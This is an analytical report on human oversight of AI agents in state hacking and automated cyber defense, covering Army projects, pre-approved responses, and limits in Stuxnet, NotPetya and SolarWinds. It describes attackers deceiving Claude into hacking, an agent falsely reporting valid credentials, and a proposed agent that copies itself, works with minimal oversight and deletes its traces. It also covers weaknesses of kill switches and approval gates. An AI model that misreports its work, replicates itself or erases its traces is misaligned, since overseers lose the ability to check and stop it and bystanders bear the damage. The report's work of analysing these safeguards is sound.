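The attackers probably limited human approval to a few points because reviewing every request would have taken too many people. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent sends 40 requests an hour for each target and that a reviewer needs 3 minutes for each one. Each target would then create 120 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy two reviewers. Thirty targets, as in the Claude Code campaign, would need 60 reviewers at a time, or 180 to cover three shifts a day. Even they would have no time to spare, so any burst of requests would create a queue.

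Now suppose that the agent works freely within its limits but must stop for five human decisions per target, perhaps the first entry, one new exploit, one step into another owner's network and two removals of data. Thirty targets produce 150 decisions. At 3 minutes each, the whole campaign takes 7.5 hours of review, about one person's working day. Even at 20 minutes each, which leaves time to find out who owns an address or to call a lawyer, the decisions take 50 hours.

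The difference grows with the agent's speed. An agent that worked ten times faster would need 20 reviewers per target under the first arrangement, while the number of entries and removals of data would depend mostly on the hacking operation. Claude peaked at several operations per second, and reviewing even one per second, at 3 minutes each, would take 180 people. The weak point of the second arrangement is the assumption of five stops, because an agent that keeps running into unfamiliar systems will stop much more often. A request at three in the morning also still needs somebody awake to answer it.

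Dotterrer and colleagues describe the same dilemma without numbers. Checking every action cancels the benefit of automation, and checking too rarely lets errors build up. They conclude that the best points for human direction remain undefined, and they expect them to vary by phase of an operation.

Fewer requests also reduce rubber-stamping, where a reviewer approves requests without judging them. Someone who answers 20 requests an hour and has found the last 200 harmless will tend to approve the next one. Refusing takes time and may annoy a commander, while the harm from a bad approval appears later, if at all. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) adds that the system chooses and ranks the options the reviewer sees, so the reviewer gradually moves from deciding to supervising. The paper calls these effects measurable but gives no measurements. A Brennan Center report on military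 AI similarly warns that people may become too willing to defer to an algorithm's recommendations.

The Claude Code campaign suggests how human approval of hacking could become a rubber stamp. An agent could confidently report a made-up claim that it has valid credentials for a sensitive server, and a reviewer could approve the request after two minutes. Asking the agent to flag its own doubts, as Dotterrer and colleagues suggest, would help only if its confidence matched its accuracy. A better request would show the reviewer the evidence: the address, the registered owner, the test output and the line of the order that covers the step. Supervisors could also test reviewers by slipping in requests that plainly break the order.

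### Army Cyber Command in 2026

In April 2026 U.S. Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the military's hacking forces, set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train AI agents. The agents fill the same work roles as people, including data engineers and exploitation analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). By August the command was running 17 teams that included agents and searched the Pentagon's networks every day. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that people were responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

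In October, Eubank told an Army conference that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026). The agents' work covers attacking networks as well as securing and defending them. A governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised, according to Ceder in Military Times. The potential time savings put considerable pressure on the board to say yes. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months.

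Eubank's description leaves some doubt about whether people approve each action beforehand, which is what "in the loop" properly means. He said that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily, and that people check the work and retrain the agents where necessary. A daily check catches errors after they happen. That is probably enough for an agent that only reads logs, but it is not enough for one that enters an adversary's network. Eubank did not list the actions that need approval beforehand.

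A further weakness of the board's method is its reliance on agents' past performance. Eubank wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as agents prove themselves, and he says that none has strayed so far, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Good performance is a sound reason to let an agent sort alerts unsupervised, but a much weaker reason to let it decide to enter a third party's network. Routine success provides little evidence about rare decisions, and the harm from one mistake there can outweigh all the hours saved. The board would do better to sort decisions by their consequences first and consider an agent's record only within each group. It will soon face hard cases on the defensive side from Project Griffin, the Army's plan for agents that respond to intruders by themselves.

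The same command also wants an offensive tool. In October, The Intercept published documents that the Army had circulated to contractors about a project called ECHOTRIBBLE. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the project's agents would move through an adversary's network by themselves, identify targets, and disable them temporarily or permanently, or delete them. One slide for vendors describes an agent on a laptop that finds other devices on the network and builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. According to the project's page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". The agents would also delete themselves afterwards, making it harder to establish what they did.

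Operators could still set initial triggers that determine what the agents attack and where, so a person would choose the class of target and accept the effect in advance. The agents would make most of the decisions between the trigger and the attack, including which machine to enter next and by what route. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, described the problem: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" In his example, which Tom's Hardware repeats, an agent might take down a US water utility that the adversary has used as a staging post on its way to the target.

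The demand for little oversight partly follows from where the Army wants to use the tool. An air-gapped network has no outside connection, so an agent inside it can neither ask for approval nor receive an order to stop. An agent there would be out of the loop in the ordinary sense, although Cyber Command's chief AI officer has said the command would never release such a tool. He may regard the triggers as sufficient human control, but then refusing to release "out of the loop" tools would rule out very little, since somebody launches every weapon.

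Eubank's assurance describes current work, and ECHOTRIBBLE is still at an early stage. Army evaluators assessed 65 proposals in early October, and nobody outside the project is known to have seen a working tool. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including how it would prevent unintended damage. If the project succeeds, Task Force Lexington's method of daily checks and gradual retraining will not work for an agent in a network that its supervisors cannot reach.

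### Three proposals compared

The simplest proposal is to require human approval at fixed points. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers on AI agents and security, classes this as the third of four levels of autonomy, in which the agent carries out parts of a task alone but needs approval at critical points. The level depends on the authority that designers give a system, and the same AI model can run at any level, so developers can keep a decision with a person even when the model is very capable. The survey also finds that offensive agents are more autonomous than defensive ones, which often need human approval. One likely reason is that researchers mostly test offensive agents on practice systems, where mistakes do no harm.

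Fixed approval points take little effort to use, and a lawyer can read the list in advance. They fail when the agent does not notice that it has reached one, as might have happened at the provider's console.

Oktenli proposes enforcing limits while the agent runs, with a mechanism outside the AI model. The mechanism would briefly hold a high-stakes action and cancel it if no authorization arrived. It would require more human involvement for more sensitive targets, and would allow each request, hand it to a person, hold it or abort it. The Claude Code campaign supports his reason for putting the mechanism outside the model, since the attackers got past Claude's own restraint by lying to it. An outside gateway that blocked every address except the mail server's would have stopped the connection to the console, whatever the agent had concluded about the console.

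But a gateway checks each step separately, and Oktenli warns that harmless steps can add up to harm. Matching human involvement to the target's sensitivity may not solve this, because someone must first know that the target is sensitive, as with the military server that also fed the aviation authority. It is also unclear who would enforce the limits inside an enemy's isolated network, where the Army controls only the agent. Oktenli describes a requirement but reports no test of a system that meets it.

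Nichols proposes a limited form of commander's intent, in which commanders would state the purpose, the conditions for aborting and the thresholds for asking a superior, then let the agents choose their methods. He suggests testing this in year-long pilots with ten-person units, each including a lawyer who shapes the authorities and boundaries before missions. The units would keep records of the mission orders, the model versions, the agents' taskings and every human intervention. This is the only one of the three proposals designed for operations in which the agent cannot communicate with its operators.

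Nichols's position also depends most on the agent's judgment. He supports it partly with his own experience of running agents at home to hunt for underpriced computer hardware, which he admits does not carry over to a fight. He also notes that a thousand agents may run on the same model and so share its flaws, whereas one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others. His commander would be accountable for every mistake, and so for the console, but no person would have decided to open it.

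The three proposals are largely compatible. The agency could tell its agent the minister's full purpose, put a gateway between the agent and every address outside the order, and leave decisions about new exploits, third parties, data removal and effects to the officer. When the company closes the flaw on the third day, the agent would ask to use the console. The officer would see the provider's name beside the request and would have to refuse it or take it to the minister, who might ask what else runs on that machine. The agency would lose a day and perhaps the mailboxes. On a network where the agent can't send such a request, the equivalent is to approve only acts that the order can settle in advance, which would rule out much of what the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do.

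## Responses approved in advance for automated cyber defense

For decades, network defenders have let software act without a person approving each action. A firewall, which filters traffic between networks, may block thousands of connections an hour using rules an administrator wrote beforehand. This is pre-authorization, which means advance approval for a person or system to take a class of actions whenever stated conditions are met.

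Approving a response in advance differs from approving a single act in what the official knows. An officer who decides to disconnect one laptop can look up who uses it and what it does. An official who approves disconnecting any laptop that contacts a certain criminal server knows the condition and the action, but not which laptops will meet the condition, or when. That official has still accepted a class of actions, which nobody in authority has done when there is no approval at all. An instruction to "keep intruders out" names no condition and no action, so it leaves an AI agent's choices practically unapproved, though it can be mistaken for pre-authorization.

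### Rules of engagement

Armed forces approve violence in advance through rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and how they may use force, including in self-defense. The public part of the American standing rules, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, gives commanders the right and the duty to defend their units without first asking permission.

A commander may respond to a hostile act (an attack or other use of force against American forces) or to hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack or other use of force against them). The response must be necessary, meaning that a hostile act or hostile intent is present, and proportional, meaning that its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what defense requires. If a patrol boat fires on a destroyer, the destroyer may sink it, even though that does more damage than the destroyer suffered. Shelling the boat's home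 port afterwards would go beyond defense.

The terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" fit hacking badly. Most intruders copy data, which governments do not usually treat as a use of force, so an intrusion often does not count as a hostile act. Hostile intent is hard to judge because spies and saboteurs use the same methods to break in. A server that attacks a network may also belong to a bystander, whereas a patrol boat that opens fire belongs to the attacker. The detailed rules for cyber operations are classified, so the public cannot tell how Cyber Command resolves these problems.

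### Inside the network and outside it

American joint doctrine divides cyber defense into internal defensive measures and response actions. Internal defensive measures, such as hunting for an intruder or removing malicious code, take place within the network a unit is defending. Response actions take place outside that network, without the permission of the affected system's owner. Under the doctrine, a military order must come before a response action, and some response actions could amount to a use of force. In the terms used earlier, a response action is state hacking with a defensive purpose.

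Automated responses range from a message to an analyst up to an attack on somebody else's machine.

| Response | What the software does | Harm if it is wrong | Does a public rule require a person to approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Warns an analyst | Wasted time | No |
| Block | Refuses traffic from an address or suspends an account | Legitimate users lose access | No |
| Isolate | Cuts a machine off from the rest of the network | Every service that relies on the machine stops | None known |
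| Deceive | Steers the intruder to decoy machines and false files | Usually small, unless it misleads the network's own users | None known, if the decoys stay inside the network |
| Act on the attacker's server | Enters or disables a machine outside the network | A bystander's system fails, or another state sees an attack | Yes, for the order; doctrine does not clearly require approval of each act under it |

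The Pentagon's AI principles and the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security also apply to the first four rows, but they require only that people can monitor, correct or switch off a system. Human approval is therefore required only when the software leaves the defended network, and even then the public rules do not rule out a standing order that covers many acts.

### MonsterMind

In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency contractor who had leaked its secrets a year earlier, told *Wired* magazine that the agency was working on software called MonsterMind. The software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected foreign attacks and could launch a counterattack without human involvement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. The NSA declined to comment on the operations he described, Business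 Insider reported, so it remains unconfirmed whether the agency ever built the program.

Snowden objected to MonsterMind's automatic counterattacks because attackers usually route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also thought the program could start a war by accident. His objection does not apply to the part of MonsterMind that would only block attacks. A person deciding whether to counterattack could be misled by the same evidence, but would have time to doubt it. An attacker who knows how the software responds can also use it to choose the victim.

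Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine* adds the legal objection that an automated response cannot, by definition, take into account Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which protects civilian objects and limits attacks to military objectives. This claim is too broad. A commander could examine a particular server in advance, determine that it is a military objective, and let software disable it if it attacks. She cannot do this for a server she first learns of when the attack arrives, which is the kind MonsterMind would have struck back at. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets as customary law.

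### Project Griffin

The U.S. Army's current plans concern its own network. On April 27, 2026, it brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise, a discussion of an imagined crisis. In the scenario, set in 2027, an enemy used AI to launch repeated waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses faster than people could respond. Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said afterwards that telling somebody to "patch faster" was unrealistic, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

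Project Griffin came out of that exercise. In August the Army asked companies for an AI system, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, to sort security alerts and act on the genuine ones. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the system would isolate machines or block traffic when suspicious behavior meets "specified thresholds", and would open a service ticket for each action. It would act only through policy enforcement points, which are existing security tools, such as Microsoft Defender, that can carry out a command on a machine.

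DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes controls that would let administrators set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds for each level of response. A "master kill switch" would stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function would reverse commands that the agents had triggered. The commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. This design is an attempt at pre-authorization because it gives people a list of actions and a condition for each.

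How much advance approval means depends on the thresholds for an automatic response. The Vanguard USA reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says the Army's existing AI monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects roughly 90 percent of malicious activity. That figure does not include how often the platform flags harmless activity, which matters much more once software acts on the result. Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and the software catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly 92 percent of the automatic responses would target harmless activity.

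A higher threshold for automatic action reduces mistaken responses but misses more attacks. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *B* the harm that the Army avoids by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the harm of acting wrongly. Acting at once makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a wrong ten-minute block does a ninth of the harm that a prompt one prevents, the threshold is 10 percent. If wrongly isolating a machine that schedules fuel deliveries does nine times the harm that prompt isolation prevents, the threshold is 90 percent. If an analyst can answer within two minutes, *B* is smaller because it includes only the damage done in those two minutes.

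After the exercise, Pugh asked whether people should be less involved in wartime than in peacetime, and Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". The formula partly supports less human involvement in wartime, because attacks may arrive faster than analysts can answer, which raises *B*. But outages also do more harm in a war. Roger Greenwell, the chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, has said that national security missions cannot tolerate outages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026). The right threshold for isolating an important machine could therefore rise in wartime. A named official should also make the switch to wartime settings, because if the settings loosened automatically as attacks increased,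 an enemy could loosen them by attacking more.

The request drew 108 submissions in about a week, and the Army cut them to ten and then two. Pugh planned to announce the two awards on October 16. According to MeriTalk, he said the system would either respond on its own within limits set by a human operator or work with the operator. The Army named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology on October 26, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. The pilot is worth a combined $2.6 million to the two companies.

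Pugh said then that the Army would use agents to scale "network defense and disruption" (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). Harper doesn't say what the agents would disrupt, but the August request covers only tools on the Army's own network, so Pugh probably meant disrupting intruders there. The Army does not appear to have told the public which of the seven functions will run without a person, or at what thresholds. Army Cyber Command, which will run the system, still keeps a person in the loop for all its agents' work. In October Eubank asked, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

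In a separate Army effort on deception, Pugh wants agents to lure attackers away from the Army's most valuable systems so that the attackers use up their tokens elsewhere. An attacking agent's owner pays for each token it uses to explore a fake server. The Army has not given a date for the deception request.

### DISA's path to automatic rules

DISA wants to reach automatic response in stages. Brian Hermann, who buys its cyber tools, hopes to automate 75 to 80 percent of what a defensive operator does in a day. MeriTalk reports that AI would at first write response rules for people to review and approve. Later, operators might become comfortable with a proposed rule "being effective right out of the gate".

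The first stage is ordinary pre-authorization, since a person reads each rule before it applies and it matters little who drafted it. The second stage saves a reviewer only a few minutes but removes human approval of the class of responses. The AI would then decide both what counts as an attack and what to do about it. DISA could keep a form of prior approval if officials set limits on the rules the AI can write. For example, the AI might be free to write any rule that blocks an outside address for up to an hour, but have to submit for review any rule that isolates a machine.

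Hermann does not claim that the Pentagon is ready for the second stage at scale. He asks how officials could accredit such decisions, or formally certify them as safe enough to use, and how to keep adversaries from hijacking the AI or poisoning the data it learns from. DISA has since kept pressing for speed. In November its director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, said that the agency could not move fast enough without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). Standardization would also make prior approval safer, because a rule tested on one network would be more likely to have the same effect on the next.

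On December 2 another DISA official, Alex Hornberger, again called for automating routine defense. At the same event, Chris Cardran, an adviser at the security company Splunk, said he wanted a human in the loop when an automated response could disrupt a network, because "we could actually cause some damage" (MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*). Neither DISA official's remarks indicate that the agency has reached the second stage.

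### An intrusion from a hospital

Suppose an Army medical center exchanges patient records with a civilian hospital, and an intruder takes over the hospital's records server and uses it to break into the Army's network. Intruders can forge a return address when they only want to flood a target with traffic, but this one needs to receive replies to break in, so it has to control the hospital's machine. The Army's sensors correctly identify the hospital's server as the source of the attack, even though the hospital has done nothing wrong.

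Automatically blocking the hospital's address stops the intrusion but also cuts off the records, so an emergency doctor at the medical center cannot see which drugs a patient is allergic to. An intruder who knows the rule can cause this deliberately by making an easily detected attack from the hospital to trigger the block. Isolating the Army machine that receives the records does similar damage and may interrupt other services. Deception works better here if the agent can move the intruder's session to a decoy without disrupting the exchange of records.

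If the agent disables the hospital's server, it follows a rule such as "disable any outside machine that attacks the network", but it also does almost exactly what Snowden feared. Disabling the server is not necessary, because the Army can stop the attack from its own side, and even if it were, the harm to patients would be hard to justify as proportional. An exception for hospitals would help little, since the agent may not recognize one. The case for acting outside the network is stronger against a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked machines, which can fill the Army's connection before any block takes effect. Even then, internet providers can often filter the traffic closer to its source without touching the machines that send it.

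### Conditions, expiry and a way to stop

For the hospital link, a meaningful order might allow the agent to move a session to a decoy and suspend the account for 30 minutes if two independent sensors detect a stolen password in use. It would forbid closing the link, limit the agent to five suspensions an hour, and expire after 90 days. A colonel would sign it after someone from the medical center has read it.

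The order's condition is a fact that an inspector can check later, unlike a conclusion such as "hostile". The half-hour limit undoes a mistake even if nobody notices it. Because the order expires after 90 days, the colonel has to look again at a network that has probably changed. The order should also lapse when engineers replace the AI model. A threshold of 90 percent confidence is useful only if the model is right about nine times out of ten when it reports that confidence, and a new model may not be.

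An adaptive agent can obey such an order if its discretion is limited to working out what is happening. Griffin's enforcement points could provide the outside check that Oktenli wants. If they accept only the approved commands, the agent cannot carry out a new kind of response, whatever it concludes. Limits on the number of actions also matter, because isolating 400 machines in a row shuts down a base, even though isolating one may be trivial. Edacheril Mathew, the chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argues that without clear limits, one system's actions could affect all of the roughly 600 organizations on the intelligence agencies' shared top-secret network.

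The weak point of a response approved in advance is the condition that triggers it. If that condition depends on the agent's own judgment of its confidence, an intruder who can feed it false data can trigger an approved action or prevent one. Using two independent sensors makes this harder, but no safeguard makes it impossible. Patching is also a poor fit for approval in advance, since a patch changes the machine's software and may crash something that nobody tested. The undo function would restore the old version, but service could already have been down for hours.

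The kill switch has a similar limit. It stops only pending actions, and a command to isolate a machine may take less than a second, so the switch will mostly prevent later mistakes. It also needs its own connection, separate from any network the agent can cut, because an operator who has to log in through a server the agent has just isolated can't use the switch.

The Army has no enforcement point on an attacker's server. It does not know in advance what software the machine runs or who else depends on it, so an agent that adapts to what it finds there would choose methods and effects that no official had considered. Prior approval could cover a short list of servers that analysts had confirmed were under the attacker's sole control, with one tested action for each. The approval would have to expire within days, because such servers soon change hands. A script could carry out such a narrow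 order, so using an adaptive agent would add risk with very little benefit.

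## Limits built into state cyber tools, and cases where they failed

A script can carry out a narrow order because its author can write the order's limits into the code. States have done this since at least 2007, mostly in tools meant for networks that operators could not reach once the tool was inside. Security companies have analyzed some of these tools, so outsiders can compare the limits with what happened. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges. It differs from NotPetya, which wiped computers around the world in 2017, and from the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which people rather than code limited the operation.

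### How code can contain a limit

Several fields of the mail-server order can be written into code fairly directly. A program can compare the machine with a description of the company's mail server before acting. Its developers can also set it not to run after the thirtieth day and leave out instructions for deleting anything.

| Limit | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target check | The program compares the machine with a description of the target and acts only if they match | A bystander's machine matches, or the target's owner changes it |
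| Cap on copies | The program counts its copies and stops at a set number | The count covers only one route or one machine |
| Expiry date | The program stops when the computer's clock passes a set date | The harm comes before the date, or the clock is wrong |
| Off switch | The program stops when it receives a signal, such as a reply from a certain server | The program has no connection, or somebody else sends the signal |
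| Locked payload | The harmful part is encrypted, and the key comes from details of the target machine | The operators have one detail wrong, so the payload never opens |
| Human selection | The program reports each infected machine, and a person picks which to exploit | The person chooses badly, and the other machines stay infected |

A locked payload is harder to get around than a target check. A criminal who captures a tool with a target check can delete the check and reuse the rest, but cannot open a locked payload without knowing the target's details. The spyware Gauss had a locked payload. But the lock also keeps outsiders who find the tool from learning what it was meant to do.

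Outsiders can sometimes trigger an off switch in malware, as happened with WannaCry. This self-spreading ransomware, which Britain and the United States attributed to North Korea, hit more than 200,000 systems in 150 countries in May 2017. It stopped running if a certain web address answered, and a British researcher halted much of the outbreak by registering that address. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes the switch as an accidental leftover from debugging.

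### What Stuxnet checked for

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. It targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to find them and act without help from its operators.

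*Stuxnet Dossier*, a report by the security company Symantec last revised in February 2011, describes the checks the worm made before it attacked. On each Windows computer, it looked for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. When it found a controller, it read the model and configuration. It went ahead with the attack only if the controller was one particular model, used one particular communications module, and had at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, made by Fararo Paya of Tehran, Vacon of Finland, or a mix of the two.

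Even then, the worm waited until the motors had run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for nearly 13 days. The centrifuges at Natanz normally turned at 63,000 revolutions a minute, or 1,050 hertz, well within that range. The worm then pushed the motors to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, which took 50 minutes. Rotors can break at excessive speed or when they pass through certain lower speeds that make them vibrate.

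Together, the checks described one plant in detail. A waterworks might have 33 frequency converters, but it would be unlikely to have them from these two firms, on this controller, running motors at this speed for two weeks.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems specialist Langner (2013) describes an older attack routine in Stuxnet that was even more specific than the later one. It closed valves to raise the gas pressure, and it relied on so many details of the plant's configuration that a change to them could have left it with no effect. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group. When a strict target check fails, the attack usually does nothing, which may ruin the operation but spares bystanders.

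An agency cannot write a check this good without a lot of skilled work and detailed knowledge of its target. Symantec guessed that the work took five to ten core developers about six months, with a copy of the plant's control equipment to test on. Langner argues that the attackers must also have had a working group of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, since empty ones respond differently to changes in speed and pressure.

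### How far Stuxnet spread

The limits on spreading were much weaker. According to Symantec, the worm deleted itself from a USB drive once the drive had infected three computers. It copied itself to a new drive only if it had infected the computer less than 21 days earlier, and it stopped infecting computers after June 24, 2012. It could also spread between computers on the same local network, but it never tried random internet addresses.

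By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent were in Iran, and even there only a tiny share can have belonged to the plant Stuxnet targeted. F-Secure, another security company, put the total at hundreds of thousands and noted that most were ordinary home and office machines. Siemens knew of 15 infected factories.

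The cap of three computers per drive failed because it did not limit the worm's total spread. Suppose that every infected computer passes the worm to one new drive, and that every drive infects three computers. The first drive infects 3 computers, their drives infect 9, and the tenth round alone infects 59,049, with every drive staying within the cap. The network routes had no comparable cap.

A better cap would have counted generations, the number of steps between a copy and the original. Under the same assumptions, a worm that stopped after five generations would infect at most 363 computers. Each copy of Stuxnet already recorded the computers its line had passed through, which was enough information for such a count. Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers may have rejected a generation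 limit because they could not know how many people's drives and laptops lay between those organizations and the centrifuges.

Accounts differ on whether the worm's developers meant it to travel so far. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), the New York Times reporter David Sanger said that a programming mistake let it pass from a centrifuge to an engineer's computer, and from there to the internet. The worm "did not detect that its environment had changed," he said. Langner says the worm could not have passed from a centrifuge to a computer, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, which could not infect computers. Schneier published the same objection in *Another Stuxnet Post*. In Langner's account, contractors carried infected laptops from Natanz to other clients, and the worm spread across continents through remote connections between companies.

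The technical evidence favors Langner's account of how the worm got out. Symantec also concluded that it left the first organizations through their work with partners. Sanger's sources could still be right that officials were surprised, since code can work exactly as written on networks that its developers misjudged. But Langner doubts that they were surprised, because the worm sent its operators the name and address of each infected computer that could reach the internet. This suggests to him that they expected it to spread to outsiders and accepted this.

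Stuxnet's spread did little damage because the limits on sabotage were separate from the limits on copying. On a home computer in Indonesia, the worm found no matching controller and left its sabotage code unused. It was still an intrusion, because the worm hid its files and opened a channel through which the operators could run any program, and owners had to clean it out. The attackers also disguised it with digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* finds that the timing of Iran's removal of about 1,000 centrifuges fits an attack in 2009. Langner cautions that the plant's problems could have had other causes.

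Stuxnet had no working off switch. The operators could send new versions through their servers until August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the connection, but Langner found that nothing in the program could remove the code from an infected controller. ProPublica, summarizing the New York Times, reports that President Obama considered halting the program after the code became public in 2010 but decided to accelerate it. If he had halted it, the operators could have stopped sending new versions, but the copies already inside the plant would have kept running. The expiry date would not have helped much either, because it stopped new infections but not the sabotage on a controller already infected.

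### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, a worm called NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. Hackers in Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not bring the data back. It spread using exploits stolen from the U.S. National Security Agency and passwords it collected from each machine.

NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine much as Stuxnet had spread beyond the organizations where it started. Foreign companies with Ukrainian offices used M.E.Doc to pay their taxes there, and their internal networks connected those offices to the rest of the business. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost computers at offices and ports around the world within hours. Nayak and colleagues, citing the journalist Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm*, put the damage at about $10 billion in 65 countries.

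Like Stuxnet, NotPetya did not scan the internet for random victims, so on paper its limits on spreading looked fairly similar. Unlike Stuxnet, it wiped whatever it reached, without checking for a particular plant, company or country. It also had no expiry date, and Nayak and colleagues found no built-in way to abort it. The closest thing to a limit was a file whose presence on a machine stopped the worm from running there. Its developers probably intended the file to prevent double infections, and defenders could use it only by creating it on one computer at a time.

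The choice of Ukrainian tax software suggests that the GRU wanted to hurt firms that did business in Ukraine. No public evidence shows whether it also wanted to spare everyone else. Russia denies involvement, and any orders are secret. The attackers may have misjudged how closely companies' networks were connected. Or they may have accepted the damage abroad, perhaps as a warning to companies thinking of working in Ukraine. Ignorance is a poor excuse, because the hidden code in the tax software collected each firm's Ukrainian company number, which would have let its operators choose victims one by one.

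Nayak and colleagues score eleven state operations for human control on a scale from 0 to 1, giving Stuxnet 0.44 and NotPetya 0.23. They call the scores illustrative, and some are hard to defend. Both tools get 0.29 for the ability to override them, although the scoring rules give zero to a tool with no way to abort. Most of the gap between the totals comes from how well the state understood its tool and how well it could predict the targets. That difference fits the code, since Stuxnet's developers could describe in advance the machines it would damage and NotPetya's could not.

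### SolarWinds

In 2020, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, also hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, a network management program sold by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the altered version. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers went on to exploit, or roughly one customer in 165.

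The SolarWinds backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks, then sent a server the name of the network it was on. The operators read the names and chose which networks to enter themselves. Nayak and colleagues leave SolarWinds out of their list of autonomous weapons because investigators attribute the actions to a human operator. The mail-server order reserves this kind of choice for the officer, but the SolarWinds operators made it only after the backdoor had entered 18,000 networks. Under an order that names one target, each of those entries would need approval.

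When people select the targets, outsiders also can't find the limits on targeting by reading the code. Nothing in this program stopped the operators from choosing a hospital or ten times as many victims. The program had an off switch, which shut it down if its server's domain name returned an address within certain ranges. In December 2020, the security company FireEye, working with Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy, took over the domain name and made it return such an address. This disabled the original backdoor, but not the additional ones the operators had installed on networks they had already exploited.

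### Three different failures

A tool can spread further than its operators meant, as Stuxnet may have done. The remedy is a tighter limit on copying, such as a cap on the number of generations or an expiry date weeks away instead of years. If the tool still spreads too far, its check that it has reached the intended target limits the damage.

A tool's effects can also go further than its operators intended even when the tool itself spreads no further than planned. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers wiped tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. A check that each machine was a modem on the right network would have passed every time. The hospital in the earlier example went offline for a similar reason, because it depended on a machine that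 the operators wanted for another purpose. To prevent this kind of failure, operators need to know who else relies on the target, which they can't learn by controlling how the tool copies itself.

NotPetya is the clearest case of a tool with no limit on what it damaged. Better intelligence about networks outside Ukraine would not have reduced the damage, because the code had no rule that could use it. A reviewer could have seen before release that it would wipe any machine it reached, and the only sensible decision would have been not to release it.

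SolarWinds does not fit any of these descriptions well, since its operators planned to reach many networks and then ignore most of them. The 18,000 customers might reasonably reject that plan as a defense, because from their point of view the intrusion went too far from the first day.

### Who answered for the damage

No one has publicly been held accountable for Stuxnet. Nayak and colleagues note that no state-responsibility proceeding or compensation followed. In the best-known American prosecution connected with it, James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to FBI agents who were investigating leaks to reporters about the operation. Obama pardoned him three months later.

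An American grand jury charged six GRU officers over the NotPetya attack in October 2020. The charges identified individuals, but Russia does not extradite its citizens and has paid no compensation. In April 2021, the United States formally blamed the SVR for the SolarWinds hack, imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. American regulators later sued SolarWinds and its security chief, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's defenses, but dropped the case in 2025.

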